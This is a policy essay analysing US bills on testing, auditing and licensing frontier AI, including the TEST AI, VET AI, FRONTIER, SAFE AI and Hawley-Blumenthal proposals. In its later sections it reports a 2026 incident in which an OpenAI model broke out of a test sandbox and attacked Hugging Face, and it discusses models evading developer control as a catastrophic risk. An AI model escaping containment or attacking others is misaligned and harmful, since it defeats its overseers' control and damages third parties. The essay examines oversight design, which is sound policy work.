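Earlier versions had a wider scope. Senator Luján's office (2023) presented the first one as a way to improve commercial and federal systems and to build government capacity for oversight. It would have required yearly assessments of how people might misuse AI, with particular attention to weapons of mass destruction. Its cosponsors included John Thune, now the Senate majority leader. The Commerce Committee's substitute, printed in U.S. Congress' *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2024), made federal systems the "primary focus". It kept the option of a classified testbed where necessary and added red-teaming. The 2025 bill drops the classified testbed and red-teaming. It is also narrower than the testbed program in S. 3952, which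 resembles the 2024 text.

The sponsors have not explained the narrowing in their public statements. One likely reason is that the government can order its own agencies to hand over files and error logs, so a bill limited to agency systems avoids the argument over what private developers must give the government. Senator Risch's office (2025) described the pilot as "laying the groundwork for broader national evaluation standards", and the bill leaves some room for that because the working group's strategy need not be limited to federal systems.

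MeriTalk (2025) reported that Brad Carson, president of ARI, supported the bill, arguing that AI was going into "high-stakes environments without independent oversight or clear standards". Federal agencies are a reasonable place to start on that problem, because people who need a benefit usually can't go elsewhere if an agency's software is poor.

### From a definition of reliability to a draft standard

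Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to screen disability applications. The system reads each file and decides whether all the required documents are there. Complete files go to a caseworker, and the rest go back to the applicant with a request for the missing papers. The working group picks this system as an early case and reliability as the property to measure. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

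In the first round, NIST defines reliability as the share of files that the system sorts correctly. Experts sort 2,000 past files by hand to supply the right answers, and a national laboratory runs the system on the same files. The system sorts 1,900 of them correctly, or 95%. If the files are a random sample of what the agency receives, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 96%.

When the reviewers look at the results, a caseworker mentions that most complaints come from people who fill in forms by hand, so the testers split the sample. The system sorted 1,568 of the 1,600 typed files correctly (98%) but only 332 of the 400 handwritten ones (83%). A second reviewer points out that if the system passes an incomplete file, a caseworker loses a few minutes, but if it returns a complete one, a disabled applicant may wait weeks longer for money. A third asks whether the system would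 give the same answer if it read the same file again, which nobody has checked.

In the second round, NIST replaces its definition with two quantities. One is the share of complete files that the system wrongly returns, reported separately for typed and handwritten forms. The other is the share of files that get the same answer on a second reading.

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the testers need roughly 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² files. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 1,800 complete files if the system wrongly returns 5% of them, and about 4,900 if it wrongly returns 15%. The 400 handwritten files in the first round were far too few. A second laboratory then repeats the test with its own sample. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the written procedure probably omits something, such as the resolution of the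 scans, and the testers revise it.

After a few rounds, NIST can draft a standard that specifies the definitions, sampling method, number of files, scanning conditions and report format. The standard can also state the test's limits, for example that the result holds only for forms in English.

Any agency with a similar system could now measure wrongful returns the same way and compare results. The agency or Congress would still have to decide how many wrongful returns are too many.

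The example also depends heavily on who takes part in the review. Without the caseworker, the review might have stopped at 95%. The bill guarantees seats on the working group to Commerce, Energy, NIST, companies and universities, but none to the agency that runs the system or to the people whose files it reads.

A finished standard would not bind anyone, either. A March 2026 draft bill from Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, goes further, also without creating an institute. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) would order NIST to write standards for the AI that agencies and their contractors use, "including minimum requirements", except in national security systems. Once NIST judged a standard ready, the standard would go to the commerce secretary to be issued under the law on federal information systems, which lets the secretary make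 standards compulsory for agencies.

### Checking claims: the VET AI Act

The VET AI Act deals with who checks an AI system and how. Its lead sponsor, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, traces it to a speech proposing a "Trust, but Verify" framework for AI, according to his office's *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*. He reintroduced the bill with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, on July 31, 2025.

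Assurance is an examination that gives other people grounds to believe a claim. The U.S. Congress' *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In internal assurance, a company's own staff examine its system, under reporting lines that encourage impartiality and prevent conflicts of interest. In external assurance, a "nonaffiliated third party" examines the system. That party must have relevant expertise, share no owners or employees with the company, and be able to demonstrate financial independence from it.

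Internal and external assurance are both meant to verify claims about what a system does and how the company tested it, and to find serious errors or vulnerabilities. Only the definition of external assurance also covers "any negative societal impact". The company that sells the benefits agency its screening system could therefore complete an internal assurance without checking whether the system's errors fall mostly on older applicants who write by hand.

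NIST would have a year to write voluntary guidelines for both kinds and would have to review them at least every two years. The guidelines would address privacy, harm to individuals, dataset quality, documentation and a company's internal controls. They would also recommend how often to examine a system, how to protect trade secrets, how to disclose results, and the minimum information a company should give its examiners. That last item could matter most, since an examiner who sees only a company's summary of its own tests can't verify much.

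A standard for model behavior might require a screening system to wrongly return no more than 2% of complete files. An assurance guideline would instead tell the examiner to check that the vendor's test files resemble the agency's real ones, rerun part of the test and record any discrepancy. If the vendor claims a 10% error rate and the examiner confirms it, the assurance has succeeded even though the system is poor. Similarly, a financial auditor can approve the accounts of a company that is losing money. The bill also forbids the guidelines to require "any specific solution", so NIST could not use them to tell developers how to build a system.

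After NIST publishes the guidelines, the commerce secretary would have 90 days to appoint an advisory committee of up to 20 people, including consumer, labor and civil rights representatives. The committee would study how other fields license or accredit their examiners, recommend qualifications for AI assurance within a year, and disband a year after that. A separate study would assess whether there are enough competent examiners and whether laboratories that NIST already accredits could do some of the work. The bill only calls for recommendations, whereas other proposals would have the government license auditors.

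Senator Capito argues for the bill in her office's *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, saying that voluntary guidelines "will only help the development of systems that choose to adopt them". Her claim is a little optimistic. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, a vendor might pay for a narrow examination of its privacy controls and then advertise the product as independently assessed.

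The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes a related weakness in safety claims, which still rely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select. The VET AI Act would leave the choice of assessor to the company. The bill requires assessors to be financially independent, which might rule out one who depends on a single developer's fees, but it does not define financial independence.

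### What Congress would gain, and what it would still lack

The guidelines would cost very little. A similar House bill, H.R. 9466, would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) expected that work to need one employee, at $270,000 in the first year, and to cost about $1 million over five years. The VET AI Act would cost somewhat more because it adds a committee and a study. Testbeds would probably cost much more than the guidelines, but nobody has published a figure. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found that the previous versions of both bills involved no direct spending and no mandates on private companies, but did not estimate what Congress would need to appropriate.

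A narrow mandate also makes failure easier to see. If NIST had published no assurance guidelines after a year, any member of Congress could point to the missed deadline, whereas a center with seventeen functions can nearly always show progress on some of them.

The argument that test methods have to come before binding rules applies to these bills too. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told Nextgov/FCW that companies' best practices usually develop into standards, and standards into regulation, according to Washington Technology's *Lawmaker set to introduce bill to standardize AI system testing*. The budget office also reviewed a 2024 bill that would have made some AI organizations certify compliance with federal testing standards. It could not determine whether the cost would pass the legal threshold for a major mandate, because nobody had written the standards yet.

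The main drawback is that neither bill provides for a permanent team. The TEST AI Act lets NIST's director hire any expert the work requires, but it authorizes no money to pay them. Whenever the benefits agency changes its forms or the vendor updates its model, somebody has to run the tests again and perhaps revise the standard. A pilot can show that this is possible, but continuing the work would require a staff with a regular budget. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, which is another reason to doubt that one round of guidelines would be enough.

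Neither bill would give the government access to unreleased models. Testers under the TEST AI Act would see systems that agencies already use, while examiners under the VET AI Act would see what a developer chose to show them. If a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, they would be unlikely to find out before its release. CAISI might find out through its voluntary agreements, but neither bill would secure its existence or funding. Congress could sensibly pass both alongside a bill for CAISI. Without that bill, they would improve the government's tests of ordinary software but leave its testing of the most dangerous models about where it is now.

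Even this modest approach has stalled. The Senate Commerce Committee approved earlier versions of the TEST AI Act and the VET AI Act on July 31, 2024, but both lapsed with that Congress. In mid-2026, LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025* page showed no action since the bill was referred to the same committee on the day it was introduced. PolicySoup's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* page showed that bill still in the committee around September.

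## A federal office that licenses private auditors

Three texts from 2026 would go further than the VET AI Act by having the Commerce Department license private auditors of AI systems, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The department would set a safety goal for the largest developers and require each of them to have an IVO, which would test against that goal. The MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, and a White House accord provides for its own auditors.

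Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a discussion draft in early June. They revised its Commerce Department sections over seven weeks of comments, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. On July 23 they introduced the result as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was pushing in August for a September markup and new language on containing models. Trahan released a revision on November 19. None of the three texts had become law by early December.

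### The case for competing auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the general idea before the bills did, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy the services of one of them. The private regulators, rather than the government, work out how to test each new model.

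Speed is the most obvious advantage. A federal rule often takes a year or more to write, and developers may release several new models in that time, while an auditor could change its tests in a week. Private firms can also offer salaries closer to those of AI companies, which helps them hire the few people who can do this work.

Having several auditors also protects against a bad test. Suppose one federal laboratory tests every model with the same 600 questions, and the questions miss an important route to a biological weapon. Every model that can describe the route would pass. Three auditors with different tests are less likely to all miss that route, and where their results disagree, the government learns that at least one test needs work.

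The design also answers the objection that companies can stop cooperating with a voluntary center, because it would require the largest developers to submit to an audit. It would depend somewhat less on who runs the Commerce Department. Under the July bill, the developer itself must publish a redacted copy of each audit report, so an administration could not keep the findings from the public just by telling a federal office to stop publishing.

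These advantages help explain why some safety researchers are enthusiastic. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed.

The weakness of this approach is that developers may prefer the auditors who find the fewest problems. Competition would then lead to lenient audits unless the government could recognize them and revoke the auditors' licenses. To do that, the licensing office would need staff who understand the tests about as well as the auditors do. Private auditors would therefore reduce the testing the government has to do, but it would still need measurement expertise.

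### Which companies, and which dangers

The June draft and the July bill both apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They differ on which developers need a licensed auditor.

Under the June test, a developer needed an IVO if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act reserves licensed auditors for "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Below them is a middle tier of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. These companies must publish a safety framework, which is a written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and hire an ordinary auditor every year to check whether they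 follow it.

The spending condition sensibly leaves out big companies for which AI is a sideline. The revenue condition is harder to defend. A laboratory that raised $20 billion, spent all of it on training and sold almost nothing would fall outside both upper tiers, although its models might be just as dangerous as a competitor's. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, but no outsider would have to examine its safeguards.

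The bill also lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. When reviewing them, the government must consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms generally let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the 10²⁶ threshold.

Both texts define catastrophic risk by its scale and its cause. The scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

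- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The July bill adds cyber weapons to the first item. It also narrows the definition. The harm must arise from a single incident, the model must contribute to it materially, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The single-incident condition could exclude very large losses. If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well treat the thefts as 1,000 separate incidents.

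Auditors would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Both texts define this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This goal is unusual for a safety law because it sets no fixed limit on risk and allows more risk for more useful models.

The goal also requires numbers that auditors may not have. Suppose (with invented figures) that a model's benefits are worth $300 billion and that the catastrophe in question would cost $10 trillion. An auditor who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $100 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 5% would calculate a loss of $500 billion and fail it. They could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions, and it would be hard to show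 that either had done a bad job. This is a serious problem because the system depends on the government spotting bad audits.

### Getting, doing and losing the job

In the June draft, CAISI's director would license the auditors. The July bill moves the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and gives CAISI no part in it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates this position. The bill has no section on the under secretary's staff or qualifications and authorizes no money for the licensing work, while the June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. Trahan's November revision proposes an Office of AI Security to support the under secretary's work.

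An applicant for a license would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would recommend and check corrections, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The July bill also requires the applicant's staff qualifications and the names of any subcontractors. The government would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation. Nobody could meet that last condition if it were read literally, because an auditor can't make a developer fix the problems it finds. The under secretary would probably read it more loosely.

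The developer would choose its auditor from the license holders and, by implication, pay it. For the yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, the FRONTIER Act bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the results. The section on IVOs contains neither rule and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the under secretary would write within 180 days.

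The June proposal would have had an IVO check both whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The July bill leaves the first job to the ordinary auditor and gives the IVO only the second. An IVO must assess the framework, the company's governance, and how the company monitors and responds to risks. The assessment covers models the company uses internally as well as those it sells, which matters because a model can escape control before anyone releases it.

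Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They could impose security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. The June draft had also let developers set "access limitations", but the July bill removed that provision. Industry critics had wanted looser requirements. One objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

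Under the July bill, an IVO might find, for example, that a model's safeguards against helping with pathogens fail in long conversations. It would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the final wording before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to state in writing what it has done or will do about the problem. The auditor would then have seven days to sign an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must file the main findings and the auditor's opinion with the under secretary and publish the redacted report.

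The auditor must repeat the exercise at least every six months. If it learns something in between that overturns an earlier finding, it has seven days to send a supplemental report.

The government must revoke a license if the auditor's plan was misleading, or if the auditor seriously departs from the plan, loses its independence or has methods that become obsolete. It must also revoke the license if models that the auditor verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. The June draft had no exception to this last ground, so an auditor could have lost its license when a flaw caused harm, even if it had warned the developer and the developer had ignored the warning. The July bill protects an auditor that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

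The main penalty an auditor would face is losing its license. The July bill forbids auditors to misrepresent their findings, but its fines for audit violations apply only to developers. Both texts protect a licensed auditor from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the auditor caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The reason is that a firm that earns a few million dollars from an audit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer who would. But the threat of a lawsuit helps keep ordinary auditors careful, and the bill does little to replace it.

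### What follows a bad report

Both texts set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. The US attorney general could sue to collect it, as could state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports. A developer that had just reached the July bill's $5 billion threshold would earn about $4.6 million a day on average, so the fine could take more than a fifth of its daily revenue. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose less than 1%.

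The larger problem is that rejecting the auditor's advice is not clearly a violation. A developer breaks the rules if it fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a report or misrepresents its response. In the pathogen example, the company could state that it plans to do nothing, receive an opinion that this is inadequate, publish the report on time and owe no fine. The under secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether the phrase refers to developers or to the auditors.

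The June draft also contained the same restriction as H.R. 9363 on using a company's information to regulate it. This could have stopped officials from acting on the reports that developers had to file. The July bill omits the restriction.

It also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model if an auditor concludes that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor must report that conclusion to the secretary within 72 hours. Violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. The June draft would have sent the same warning to the attorney general within seven days and gave nobody the power to suspend a model.

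That leaves only advice for dealing with a problem that is serious but perhaps not imminent, such as weak safeguards on a model that might help with a pathogen next year. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revision would let the government tell a developer to fix a fault without first declaring an emergency. This is probably the revision's most important change, because a regulator could use the auditor's report as evidence. But the regulator would then have to defend its own judgment of a risk that two competent auditors might estimate very differently.

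### When companies choose their own checkers

Under the June and July texts, a developer can replace an auditor it finds too strict. There may be only a handful of very large developers, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a large share of its income. Most cases in AI safety are close, and even an honest auditor might give the client the benefit of the doubt to avoid that loss.

Aviation is the best-known example of what can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every airplane, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work. From 2009, Boeing selected these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified under this system in 2017, had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and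 March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation described a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. Key FAA officials also did not know how powerful the final version of the software was. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it.

The comparison with IVOs is imperfect because an IVO's staff would not be on the developer's payroll. American flying also became far safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work, so delegation does not always fail. The more useful lesson is that a checker inside the company can learn of a problem that never reaches the regulator. The July bill partly addresses this by having the auditor report directly to the government, but the auditor still has to learn of the problem first.

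Credit rating agencies are a closer match. They are separate, competing companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has formally recognized some of them since 1975. The company that issues a bond usually picks the agency and pays for the rating, so before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities could choose whichever agency offered the highest rating. The federal commission that investigated the crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Federal recognition did not keep the agencies honest, and competition seems to have made the problem worse.

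A 2006 law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, whereas the under secretary would approve each auditor's methods in advance and could revoke its license if those methods became obsolete. The rating agencies show what happens when the government recognizes private checkers without supervising their methods, so they give less reason to reject a system that includes such supervision, provided that the office is competent enough to carry it out.

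The drafters respond to the conflict-of-interest objection mostly in the bill's text. Auditors would have to disclose their sources of money and audit the independence of their own leaders and staff. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an auditor's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. These protections are sensible, but under the July bill the developer would still choose its own auditor.

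The November revision changes that by having the government assign evaluators to developers. There is fairly good evidence that this helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid it a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of its measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

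The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also far easier to remeasure than catastrophic risk. Still, the result suggests that the usual arrangement corrupts audits, and that a government can fix much of the problem without hiring all the auditors itself.

In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final financial reform law called for a study first, and the SEC never set up the board. Companies tend to resist losing the right to choose who checks them, and Trahan's revision may well meet the same opposition.

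Assignment also changes the original case for a market, because auditors would compete for government assignments instead of developers' business. This is better if officials reward the auditors that find real problems. But officials could also send a lenient auditor to a company the administration likes and a harsh one to a company it dislikes. Random assignment among qualified auditors would reduce that danger, as it did in Gujarat, but it requires having several of them.

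### From a freeze on state laws to a federal minimum

The provisions on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, have changed as much as those on audits. The June draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have applied general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulated what happens once a model is in use. For example, a state could have set rules for a hospital's chatbot but not for how the developer trained the underlying model.

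The freeze would have lasted three years. Trahan's office defended the exchange in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), arguing that the draft would turn leading state laws on transparency and auditing into nationwide standards. In the same week, OpenAI proposed a similar plan, which it called "reverse federalism." Congress would adopt the main state laws and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

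The timing would have favored developers. The freeze on state authority would have begun when the president signed the law and lasted three years. Developers would have had a year to hire an IVO, and that requirement would have expired on the same day as the freeze, so states would have received about two years of federal audits in return.

The July bill narrows the subject and removes the end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. They could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases and regulate the people who use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

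The word "new" makes this unclear, because SB 53 became law in 2025 and California could argue that its obligations are old ones. If the sponsors' reading prevailed, the state would lose its rules at once, but developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal safety framework. Licensed audits would start even later, because the deadline for hiring an IVO is one year after the first IVO with room for clients is licensed.

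*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review. It also notes that the July bill dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Members of the public can still report an incident to the under secretary, but an employee who does so could lose their job. This weakens the audit system, because employees often know about things that auditors have not thought to ask about.

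Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum. States could not exempt developers from them but could require more. If federal law required an assessment every six months, for example, a state could require one every three. This removes most of the risk that a weak or badly run federal office would leave the country with less protection than it has now. It also removes much of what the earlier texts offered developers, who wanted one set of rules instead of several, so the revision may be harder to pass.

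California adopted its own law on private verification, SB 813, in September 2026. State Senator Jerry McNerney's early version of the bill, from 2025, would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but a developer that earned it would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries its AI caused. The federal texts instead impose fines on developers that refuse an audit.

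A reward is easier to enact, but it gives the developer a direct financial reason to look for a lenient certifier, and injured people would bear part of the loss from a bad certificate. The federal texts avoid this because they protect the auditor, but not the developer, from lawsuits. A voluntary program like McNerney's might survive the July bill's preemption clause, since it imposes no obligation on a developer that stays out. If federal law set a minimum standard instead, preemption would hardly be an issue, and California could run its own verification program alongside the federal one.

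## Government testing with the power to block a model

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would not be fined for declining to act on its auditor's warning unless the danger was imminent enough for the commerce secretary to step in. Other proposals would make federal testing a condition of release or let an official block a release. The two newest are the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Both appeared in the first week of December 2026, and neither has passed either chamber.

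### Why a warning may not be enough

A company can have accurate test results and still have a financial reason to release a dangerous model. In a hypothetical example, a developer would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of in three months. Tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance that the early release will help somebody cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, so the developer ought to wait. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. Its shareholders can therefore expect to gain from the early release, even if everybody believes the test.

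Better tests would not change this. Neither would the threat of lawsuits, because the company could not pay the damages. Someone who counts the other $9.5 billion has to make the decision. This is probably the best argument for a power to block, and it holds even if everyone at the company is careful and honest.

Competition adds to the problem, since a careful developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and argued that Congress had already failed once by letting social media companies regulate themselves.

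The government can already warn the public or cancel a contract after a release. These steps may be enough for a closed model, which its developer can switch off, but they do little about an open-weight model, because people can keep the copies they have downloaded.

The argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* recounts a hearing held about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told Senator Cantwell that no other field answers massive safety concerns with "paperwork". He overstated this slightly, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but they must meet binding federal standards, and the government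 can order a recall.

ARI and the other groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September also wanted binding standards for AI, and asked for models to be examined before companies use them internally as well as before they sell them.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory federal testing on September 29, 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act.

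Every developer of such a model would have to take part. On request, it would also have to give the department:

- the model's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with which anyone who has enough computers can run a copy;
- the interface or other software through which people use it;
- details of its training and architecture.

Nobody could release a covered model, even as open source, without meeting these obligations. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. (In the FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day is the most that an ordinary violation can cost.)

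The department would test how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". It would use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and test in classified settings where necessary. Where feasible, it would also arrange outside assessments and blind evaluations. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

The bill bans release only for developers that fail to take part or to hand over material, so the department cannot block a model because of the report's findings. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals", but the bill does not require approval.

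The department could still hold up a release by being slow. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define "participate", so a developer might not know whether it has met its obligation until testing ends. The ban also has no start date. Read literally, it would apply from the day the president signed the bill, up to 90 days before the program existed.

The definitions are also very broad. An adverse incident includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify. This breadth matters less while no official can block a model based on a test, but it would matter a great deal if a later law adopted the same definitions as a standard.

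The bill is meant to prepare for a later law. Its stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for oversight. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI hardware. The program would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

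Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation, and pointed out that it provides no new funding. The prediction seems fair, since the bill calls for licensing proposals. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, thought the bill did too little. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomed it as a first step but regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they train a model or start using it internally. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, has cautioned that pre-deployment testing "is not enough" and should be combined with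 reports of what goes wrong after deployment. The bill has no standing system for such reports.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* page lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction.

### The 2024 review office

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan proposed a real power to block models nine months before S. 2938. They introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. AGORA's page on the bill now lists it as defunct.

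The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed under secretary. It is still worth knowing because it sets out a blocking procedure in detail:

1. The office designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It also sets a baseline, which is a measure of what a person could do without a frontier model.
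2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends in the results with a notice that it wants to release the model. FedScoop called this a "take-home test".
3. The under secretary may open a review and ask for more material. The review must end within 90 days.
4. If the developer has not sufficiently reduced the risks, the under secretary may prohibit the release, and must notify the developer within five days and explain why.
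5. The developer may request another review, also limited to 90 days, and may appeal to the commerce secretary, who has 90 days to decide.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

The baseline is sensible because it ties the decision to uplift, so a model would not fail for repeating information found in any library. The take-home test is weaker because a company that wants a good result controls how hard it tests its own model, although the office could ask for more material if the results looked too good.

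The bill forbids the release of a model that the office has prohibited, but it does not expressly require a developer to wait while the office reviews a model. It leaves timelines to regulations. Unless those regulations set a waiting period, a company could perhaps release a model the day after giving notice.

### Evaluators inside the company

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, 2026. A discussion draft followed on December 2, according to a Beyer press release carried by Targeted News Service. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments, so the text may well change before anyone introduces it.

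According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three frontier AI bills now before Congress. The other two are the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

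Federal examiners already work on site at the largest American banks, where they can see problems as they develop without waiting for the bank to send a report. An evaluator inside an AI company might similarly notice halfway through training that a model had become much better at hacking. Bank regulators rotate their examiners for fear that those who spend years at the same bank will come to share its point of view.

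Testing before internal use may be the SAFE draft's most useful provision. S. 5616 and S. 2938 define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so their bans would not have applied to a model that escaped from its developer's own sandbox, as in the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE draft might not have prevented that attack either, because a model can escape during a safety test, but on-site evaluators could at least check the sandbox first.

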